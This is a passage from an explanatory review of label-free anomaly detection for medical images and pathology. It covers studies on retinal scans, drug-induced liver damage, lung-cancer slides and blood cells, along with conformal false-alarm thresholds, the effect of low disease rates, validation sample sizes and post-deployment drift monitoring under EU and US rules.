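D = 1 − cos(F_T, F_S) + ‖F_T − F_S‖

where F_T and F_S are the teacher's and student's features. The score of a B-scan adds up the largest error at each level, and the score of the whole eye is that of its worst B-scan. As in PatchCore, using the maximum keeps small lesions from being averaged away.

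The test set had 118 normal eyes and 2,850 eyes with one of seven diseases. The AUROC averaged 94% across the diseases, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Diseases that strongly deform the retina, for example through fluid build-up, were easier to detect. On two public collections, where the task was to judge single B-scans, the AUROC was between 81% and 87%. In one of these collections, even the B-scans without marked lesions came from diseased eyes, which probably made the task harder.

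These are good results for a detector with so little training data, but the test conditions were very different from those of a screening programme. About 96% of the eyes were diseased, whereas most people who attend screening are healthy. The 118 normal eyes are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. The scans also came from clinical studies that accepted only images of sufficient quality.

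Taking the maximum score across an eye's B-scans also gives eyes with more B-scans more chances of a high score, and the number per eye varied from 25 to 261. Aresta and colleagues assigned diagnoses according to which study an eye came from. If the studies of healthy and diseased eyes used different numbers of B-scans, that difference alone could have affected the ranking.

### Drug damage that nobody has seen before

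In toxicology, examples of abnormal tissue may be impossible to collect in advance, because a new compound can damage tissue in a way that no earlier compound did. Healthy tissue is plentiful, since every animal study includes a control group that receives no drug.

In *Learning image representations for anomaly detection*, Zingman, Stierstorfer and colleagues (2022) built a detector of abnormal mouse liver tissue at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. They first trained a network to sort healthy tissue into 16 categories by organ, species (mouse or rat) and stain. These labels took almost no extra work because they come with the slides. An extra loss pulled the features of healthy mouse liver close together. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around normal data, then learned the region where those features lie.

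To stop the network from relying on colour, the researchers randomly gave images from one category the colours of another. Without this step, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased tissue) fell from 95.9% to 92.7%.

They tested the detector on mice with fatty liver disease. The table gives AUROCs averaged over two stains.

| Method | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the 16 tissue categories | 98.2 |
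| Autoencoder, with settings tuned on diseased tissue | 94.7 |
| PatchCore | 86.2 |
| Self-supervised features from the same tissue (SimSiam) | 84.1 |
| ImageNet features | 82.1 |

Tissue from other organs made a large difference here, unlike in the gut-biopsy study. When the researchers left mouse liver out of the 16 categories, so that the network never learned to tell it from other tissue, balanced accuracy fell to 84.2%. Comparing organs probably helped more here because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, whereas the gut-biopsy study's network, CTransPath, had already learned from 32,220 tissue slides. If so, other organs are most useful to laboratories that lack a good pretrained network for their kind of image.

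The more relevant test used a compound that pathologists already knew to be toxic. Although the detector was trained only on healthy tissue, the share of liver it flagged rose with the dose. It also flagged blood vessels and folded tissue in untreated mice. Toxicologists can tolerate some of these false alarms because they can look for an increase from the control group to the treated groups, a comparison that isn't available for a single patient's biopsy.

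The detector was weaker on small, local damage. In another experiment, mice recovered for several weeks after a chemical had injured their livers. Pathologists still found slight inflammation, but the detector's output was no different from its output for healthy mice. Zingman and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss damage confined to one or a few image tiles.

In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) added examples of known damage. Their system labels every pixel as healthy, as one of several known lesions or as unknown. It uses DINOv2, a foundation model that they adapted with pathologists' annotations. The system marks a pixel as unknown if the pixel's Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class is too large.

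The system uses a separate threshold for each class. With a single threshold for all classes, it labelled 28.1% of known lesion pixels as unknown. Separate thresholds reduced this to 3.6% but raised the share of unknown pixels mistaken for a known lesion from 0.7% to 10.5%. This is probably a good trade-off for a toxicologist, who will look at the area in either case.

To test the system on unknown damage, the researchers left out of training both apoptosis, in which single cells die, and faults in staining or processing. Averaged over all categories of abnormality, the system classified 0.16% of abnormal pixels as healthy, and it flagged 0.35% of healthy pixels as abnormal. Softmax confidence from the same network classified about 30% of the unknown pixels as healthy. The researchers chose the operating point without using either unknown category, as a laboratory would have to.

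Two categories are a small sample of the effects a new drug might have, and one of them is not a disease. When Graf and colleagues reanalysed the earlier toxic compound, the damage that rose with the dose was vacuolation (bubbles inside the cells), which the system reported by name, so it was a known lesion. The 2022 detector, which had no examples of damage, is therefore better evidence that unexpected toxicity can be detected, while the 2026 system gives a toxicologist far more detail. The 2026 system also marked some healthy liver as unknown because the cells had stored less sugar than those in most of the training slides.

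### Guarding a lung-cancer classifier

The TRUECAM framework protects a diagnostic model from slides it cannot handle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, the preprint that introduced it, applied it to classifiers for the two commonest lung cancers. It has since appeared in the journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. TRUECAM adds three things to a classifier:

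1. **Features that preserve distance.** An ordinary network may give very different images almost the same features. TRUECAM limits this and replaces the last layer with one that can estimate its own uncertainty.
2. **Removal of ambiguous tiles.** Much of a lung slide shows tissue that says nothing about which cancer is present. TRUECAM groups the tiles by their features and drops the group that neither cancer dominates, which held two-thirds of the training tiles.
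3. **Conformal prediction.** The classifier may answer with one cancer or with both, and "both" means that it is unsure. Using cases with known diagnoses, the method decides when to give both answers, so that the answer includes the true cancer in, say, 95% of patients.

The 95% guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those in the calibration set. When the researchers added an equal number of patients with cancers outside the lung, the answer included the true cancer only 47.8% of the time, because half of the patients had no correct answer available.

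The outliers were 698 slides from 631 patients, including slides of bladder, uterine, eye and adrenal cancers. They came from the same American archive as the lung slides. The anomaly score was low confidence, averaged over tiles.

| Version of the classifier | AUROC for non-lung cancers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network | 87.6 |
| With distance-preserving features | 89.8 |
| With ambiguous tiles removed as well | 94.9 |

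Most of the gain came from discarding tiles. A plausible reason is that uninformative tissue makes ordinary lung slides look uncertain, so removing it makes the foreign slides stand out. Discarding tiles is a simple step that could be added to other slide-based detectors, although it requires class labels.

At the threshold that caught 99% of the outliers (non-lung cancers), TRUECAM also rejected 39% of the valid lung cases. If ten of every 1,000 slides were misfiled, it would reject about 386 lung slides to catch them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a less strict threshold and have the classifier return "unsure" more often to allow for the outliers that get through. In simulations, this kept the share of answers containing the true cancer close to 95% as the number of outliers varied widely.

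The lung classifier's home university, PolyU (2026), reports that TRUECAM also works for subtypes of breast, brain and kidney cancer, and for a task with 46 cancer classes. The preprint's outlier test did not include rare lung cancers, which were the hardest for the ZIO detector of Kahya and colleagues. TRUECAM's 94.9% is therefore good evidence that it can stop misfiled slides, but little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar lung tumour.

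### Blood cells and coded health records

Blood laboratories have a similar problem with blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, CytoDiffusion, on named types of blood cell. To classify a cell, the model adds noise to the image, predicts the noise once for each cell type and picks the type with the smallest error. Its designers expect it to represent unfamiliar cells poorly, which should make those cells detectable.

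In one test, researchers left blasts out of training. CytoDiffusion detected 90.5% of blasts and correctly accepted 96.2% of normal cells, while a standard image classifier detected only 28.1% of blasts. CytoDiffusion still needed class labels for the normal cells.

These are rates per cell, but a doctor needs an answer per patient. In a healthy person's sample of 200 cells, CytoDiffusion would wrongly flag seven or eight. A laboratory would need a rule for how many flagged cells are worrying, and that rule might miss a patient with only a few blasts. At 1.8 seconds per cell, processing the sample would take six minutes on the researchers' hardware.

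Hospitals and family doctors also hold coded records of symptoms, tests and prescriptions. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested MendelScan, which searches such records with a separate algorithm for each of 34 rare diseases. The algorithms rarely flagged people without the disease (median specificity 99.9966%), but they typically missed most people who had it (median sensitivity 3.8%).

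Unlike a label-free detector, MendelScan needs experts to describe each disease before it can search for cases. Its low sensitivity shows that this approach can miss many cases even when the diseases are known. A detector of unusual records might catch more cases, but it would probably also raise far more false alarms, because patients' records differ for many harmless reasons.

### What only prospective use could show

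Archive studies can compare methods on identical cases, include diseases that a hospital sees once in several years, and show which conditions a detector misses, but they usually treat the original diagnosis as correct. Dippel and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.1% and 10% of pathology cases contain significant diagnostic errors. If pathologists had overlooked a rare disease on 1% of the 1,973 common slides, about 20 anomalies would be in the "normal" group, and every correct flag on them would count as a false alarm.

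Similarly, in the mouse livers, Graf and colleagues' system flagged several unannotated areas, and a pathologist then confirmed that they contained dying cells. In a prospective study, doctors could investigate such disagreements while the patient might still benefit.

Archive collections are also cleaner than a hospital's daily intake. The dermatology study removed cases with more than one condition, the Munich test left out badly torn slides, and the retinal study used scans good enough for clinical trials. A detector in daily use would receive the kinds of cases and slides these studies excluded, poorer scans, and images that look different because a laboratory has replaced its scanner or stain.

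People may also behave differently once a detector is in use. A pathologist might look less carefully at slides that software has cleared, or spend more time on false alarms than they save on cleared slides. Graf and colleagues left measuring pathologists' workload to future work. The shares of cleared biopsies in the Berlin study show how many slides software could have set aside, not how many hours that would have saved.

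Even accurate flags may not help patients. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, describes a British trial in which software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, but patients did not get a lung cancer diagnosis any sooner. David Baldwin, the chief investigator, said hospitals would have to reorganise their response to alerts, with better coordination, more resources and same-day action. A flag for an unknown disease would probably need even more follow-up, since it does not indicate which test to order next.

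## Setting thresholds, validating and monitoring with few abnormal cases

Before using a detector, a hospital has to choose a threshold and estimate how many abnormal cases will score below it. Normal cases are enough to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, but estimating the miss rate requires abnormal cases, which are as scarce for testing as for training.

### A false-alarm rate from normal cases alone

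Anomaly scores have no natural unit, so a laboratory can't tell in advance how many normal biopsies will score above 0.7. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the false-alarm rate usually becomes clear only once the system is in use. It also warns that a high rate can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to the alerts.

Conformal p-values solve this problem. The laboratory sets aside n normal cases that it did not use in training, known as the calibration set. For a new case x with anomaly score s(x), it calculates

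p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags the case if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate it will accept. Suppose two of 99 calibration biopsies score at least as high as a new one. Then p = 3/100, and the laboratory flags the biopsy at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

If the new biopsy is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any detector, but it fails if a new scanner changes the scores.

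It also fails if the detector has learned from the calibration cases, because familiar cases tend to get low scores, which makes the threshold too low. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a study of detectors for computer-generated chest X-rays, set its thresholds with 3,000 genuine images. The researchers found that they had already used data from 86 of the patients to train or tune one older detector, and removed those patients from that detector's calibration set.

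The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how far one laboratory's false-alarm rate may stray from α. With 100 calibration cases and α = 10%, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 15%. With 1,600 cases, even 12% is very unlikely. A lower α requires more cases for the same relative precision. At α = 1%, 1,600 cases still leave about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%.

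Bates and colleagues also describe corrected p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, or any other share the user chooses. The correction makes anomalies harder to detect. With 1,000 calibration cases, it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

Normal cases can't provide a similar guarantee that the detector will catch anomalies. A detector that gave every biopsy a random score would meet the 5% limit on false alarms and catch 5% of lymphomas. The calibration set contains no lymphomas, so its results would be the same whether lymphomas scored high or low.

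The size of the calibration set also limits what even an excellent detector can find, which matters when a laboratory wants to control the share of its flags that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of a batch of m cases and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k cases with the smallest p-values, which keeps the average share of false flags at or below α.

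*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) applies this to a batch of 1,000 cases with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either at least ten cases or none. A perfect detector finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five. A batch of 1,000 Cambridge biopsies would contain about six cases of dysplasia or cancer, so the laboratory would need at least 1,666 calibration cases to guarantee that a perfect detector finds them.

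AUROC is a poor guide to performance under such strict limits. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find.

### Why most flags are wrong when disease is rare

In the Cambridge audit by Shenoy and colleagues, 0.64% of biopsies showed dysplasia or cancer. At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of these cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 558 of every 10,000 biopsies, and only about 61 of those (11%) would show dysplasia or cancer.

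For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 95% of the disease, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. Checking a rate this low takes a long time, even though normal cases are plentiful. With n normal cases and a false-alarm rate of α, the relative uncertainty in the measured rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so measuring it to within about a tenth of its value would take about 16,000 normal biopsies. Addenbrooke's would need more than five years to collect that many.

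The 11% figure is a simplification because it counts all other findings as normal. Only 73.76% of the Cambridge biopsies were normal, and a label-free detector would probably flag many of the rest. Suppose it has the same 5% false-alarm rate on normal and coeliac tissue but flags half of the inflammation, adenomas and other findings. Then only about 5% of its flags would be dysplasia or cancer. Many of the other flags could still be useful to a pathologist, so the right figure depends on what the laboratory wants the detector to find.

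The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the abnormality is. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) prospectively tested a commercial system on 848 consecutive cases at three health boards in Wales. The system is not label-free, since it learned from 1.7 million labelled patches. It flagged all 40 malignant cases and 23 others as cancer, so 63.5% of these flags were correct. In this study, 4.7% of cases were malignant. At the Cambridge rate of 0.64%, only about 18% of flags would be correct with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

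### How many anomalies a test needs

A perfect result on a few anomalies is weak evidence. If a detector's true miss rate is r, the chance that it misses none of n anomalies is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples, this is close to 3/n. The table also shows how long Addenbrooke's would need to collect that many cases of dysplasia or cancer.

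| Anomalies tested, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3 months |
| 20 | 14% | 9 months |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37.5 years |

Aslam and colleagues report such limits for the Welsh study, using a slightly stricter, two-sided calculation. The system caught all 40 malignant cases, but its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 91.2%. It also caught all 12 cases of low-grade dysplasia or adenoma, for which the lower limit was 75.8%.

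These limits apply only to the mix of diseases tested, so testing a detector on 200 carcinomas would reveal very little about how it performs on lymphomas. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) applies confidence limits to whole categories of data instead of single cases, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know about unfamiliar diseases. By the same formula, a detector that worked on 20 randomly chosen diseases could still fail on 14% of all diseases. Diseases in an archive are not a random sample, however, because those that doctors overlook are missing.

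If the detector does miss some anomalies, the laboratory has to estimate a rate, which usually takes more cases. Ye and colleagues quote a bound on how many cases are enough to estimate the share of anomalies below any threshold to within ε, with probability 1 − δ:

n > (1 / 2ε²) · log(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · ((2 − π) / π)²

Here n is the total number of normal and abnormal cases, and π is the share that are abnormal. The last factor grows roughly as 1/π², so halving the share of anomalies roughly quadruples the required n. The table uses ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%.

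| Share of anomalies | Cases required by the bound |
|---|---|
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 5% | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.64% | 85 million |

The bound Ye and colleagues proved for relative scoring bias (the difference in recall between two detectors) is at least 16 times as large. In their simulations with 10,000 validation cases, estimates of this difference varied half as much when 20% of the data were anomalies as when 1% were.

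These bounds give a number of cases that is certainly enough, and a laboratory could manage with far fewer. If a doctor has labelled every anomaly, the laboratory can apply the inequality behind the bound to the anomalies alone, which requires 738 of them. At a rate of 0.64%, that means about 115,000 biopsies, or 28 years' worth at Addenbrooke's. If the laboratory fixes one threshold in advance and the true sensitivity is near 95%, the ordinary formula for a percentage gives a margin of error of 5 points with about 73 anomalies, which would take less than three years to collect. The bound is therefore too pessimistic to use for planning, but even 73 anomalies, the most favourable estimate, is more than a hospital would have for most single rare diseases.

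### Tuning on the anomalies in the test set

If engineers choose a label-free detector's settings by comparing results on a test set that contains anomalies, and then report the best result, they have used those anomalies to help build the detector.

Testing several versions of a detector on the same anomalies and reporting the best result also inflates the reported sensitivity. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 20 anomalies, and each has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the results were independent, there would be a 76% chance that the best version caught at least 19 anomalies, for a reported sensitivity of at least 95%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it grows as the number of anomalies falls.

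The choice can matter far more when the versions differ, as it did when Cui and colleagues used abnormal images to decide when to stop training.

The safest approach is to finalise everything before looking at the test cases. In the Welsh study, the health boards supplied 150 separate cases, chosen to cover all the relevant stomach lesions. The researchers used these to set the thresholds and changed nothing afterwards. This made the test fair, but the anomalies in those cases could not be used for testing. To test detection of unknown diseases, the tuning and test anomalies should also come from different diseases, as they did in the dermatology study by Roy and colleagues.

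A laboratory needs no abnormal cases to check whether its calibration set is large enough for any flag to be possible, or whether the false-alarm rate on new normal cases is near its target. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that checks like the one on calibration-set size can rule out a design but can't confirm that it will detect any anomalies.

### Noticing that the incoming images have changed

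After installation, a hospital also needs to know whether its images still resemble the calibration set. It can use a control chart, which plots a number such as the daily count of flagged images and raises an alarm when that number leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the aim as keeping false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible.

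Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day, its detector normally flags 5% of them, and a control chart raises an alarm when there are 12 or more flags in a day. False alarms would occur about once every eight months. If a new scanner doubled the share of flagged images, the chart would take three or four days on average to raise an alarm. If a new disease appeared in 1% of patients and the detector flagged every case, the chart would take about two months. Control charts are therefore suited to detecting changes that affect many images, but rare diseases have to be detected in individual cases.

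*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested charts of this kind in a simulation with 100 images a day for 60 days. The charts detected three changes, all of them large: from chest X-rays to other X-rays, from adults to children, and from one public collection to another.

The mix of patients can also shift without any image looking unusual, for example when a clinic starts to see mostly patients from one ethnic group. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such shifts with 130,486 retinal images. This could matter because the sensitivity of their classifier to diabetic eye disease ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

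Their best method trained a second classifier to tell the original images from the new ones. If the classifier could do this on images it had not seen, the two sets were different. The table shows how many new images the method used in each simulation and how long a clinic with 100 images a day would take to collect them.

| Change | New images used | Time at 100 a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
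| Images of much lower quality than before | 150 | 1.5 days | 100% |
| Different mix of image quality or other eye diseases | 1,000 | 10 days | 100% |
| Different mix of men and women | 30,500 | 10 months | 79% |

A detected change in the data may not harm the model's performance. *CheXstray* (2022), a drift monitor for chest X-rays, combines patient details, scanner data, image features and the monitored model's predictions into one measure. In its tests, this measure needed no new diagnoses and generally agreed with the model's performance. However, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found that monitors could detect real changes in chest X-rays while overall performance stayed the same.

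In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed the same. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one on the predictions raised none. When they altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, the feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the prediction monitor 52%.

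The feature monitor's signal was no better than a simple average at predicting the drop in accuracy of the classifiers' probabilities. Changes in the average prediction worked best for that, but a feature signal was best at predicting how much worse the classifiers would rank patients. Neither classifier reached the quality that the researchers had required in advance, so the results may not carry over to a clinical model. They still suggest that a hospital should watch both features and predictions, and check some diagnoses before concluding that an alarm means harm.

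### Monitors in hospitals

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, say that few if any articles describe practical experience of monitoring radiology algorithms. They describe monitoring 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic's system sends an alert when images come from an unfamiliar scanner model or a setting falls outside the range seen before.

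Simple checks found important problems. Weekly run counts for two algorithms dropped to zero because changes elsewhere in the hospital had stopped images from reaching them. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Staff then had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. The team traced the failures to large images and thin slices and stopped sending those to the algorithm. Cook and colleagues don't report how many alerts were false or how quickly the alerts caught each problem.

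The closest test of a label-free image monitor was a simulation. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran stored chest X-rays through a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts. The platform used a foundation model to turn each X-ray into features and measured how far they were from the average, much as Mahalanobis distance does. At one trust, it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays (8.7%).

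That alarm rate mostly reflects how the researchers set the threshold. They based it on the 90th percentile of the scores in resampled versions of the same 898 X-rays, so it would have flagged somewhat under 10% of almost any collection. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, but their breakdown covers 66 images, not 78. Most of the 66 showed badly positioned patients, and others showed implants or artefacts. Finding such images is useful for quality control, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect an unfamiliar disease.

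Results appeared on the dashboard 20 seconds after an image arrived, but the study did not measure how long the monitor would take to detect a lasting change or how much work its flags would create. At the other trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. A hospital would need to keep such records longer to investigate an incident months later.

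*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that first runs each model and records every input and output without showing the results to doctors. A hospital could test a label-free detector in the same way and measure its false-alarm rate in practice before the flags affect anyone.

Finding missed cases is harder. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists check a random selection of the X-rays that software has reported as normal. For rare diseases, a small selection would contain almost no missed cases. If the detector in the base-rate example had processed all the Cambridge biopsies, it would have missed about two of the 40 cases of dysplasia or cancer. Checking a random 5% of the biopsies it passed would find one missed case about every 15 years.

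The Welsh study gives clearer evidence about alarms, but its system was supervised. False alerts, for either cancer or early warning signs, occurred in 4.6% of all cases. The system also identified six cancers in the routine queue, where the median wait was up to 26 working days. Aslam and colleagues only simulated the new order of work, so they did not measure time saved or how the alerts affected pathologists. None of these studies measured the false-alarm rate, detection delay and workload of a label-free detector in live clinical use.

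### What regulators require

Medical software has an intended use, and the maker and the hospital are responsible for managing inputs outside it. The Welsh system was approved only for stomach tissue. Pathologists therefore identified and excluded 134 of the 982 uploaded cases (14%), which showed tissue from elsewhere, such as the duodenum or colon. A label-free detector could help with this task in daily use, and it would be easier to validate than a detector of unknown diseases because examples of other organs are plentiful.

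Makers of medical devices also have to monitor them after sale. Koch and colleagues say the EU's Medical Device Regulation made this duty stricter. For the United States, they point to guiding principles for machine learning and to plans that set out in advance how a maker may change a model. They propose their tests for shifts as one way to meet the duty. Practice seems to lag behind. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

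The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The original Act put medical devices in the second group, so the August 2028 date probably applies to a diagnostic detector.
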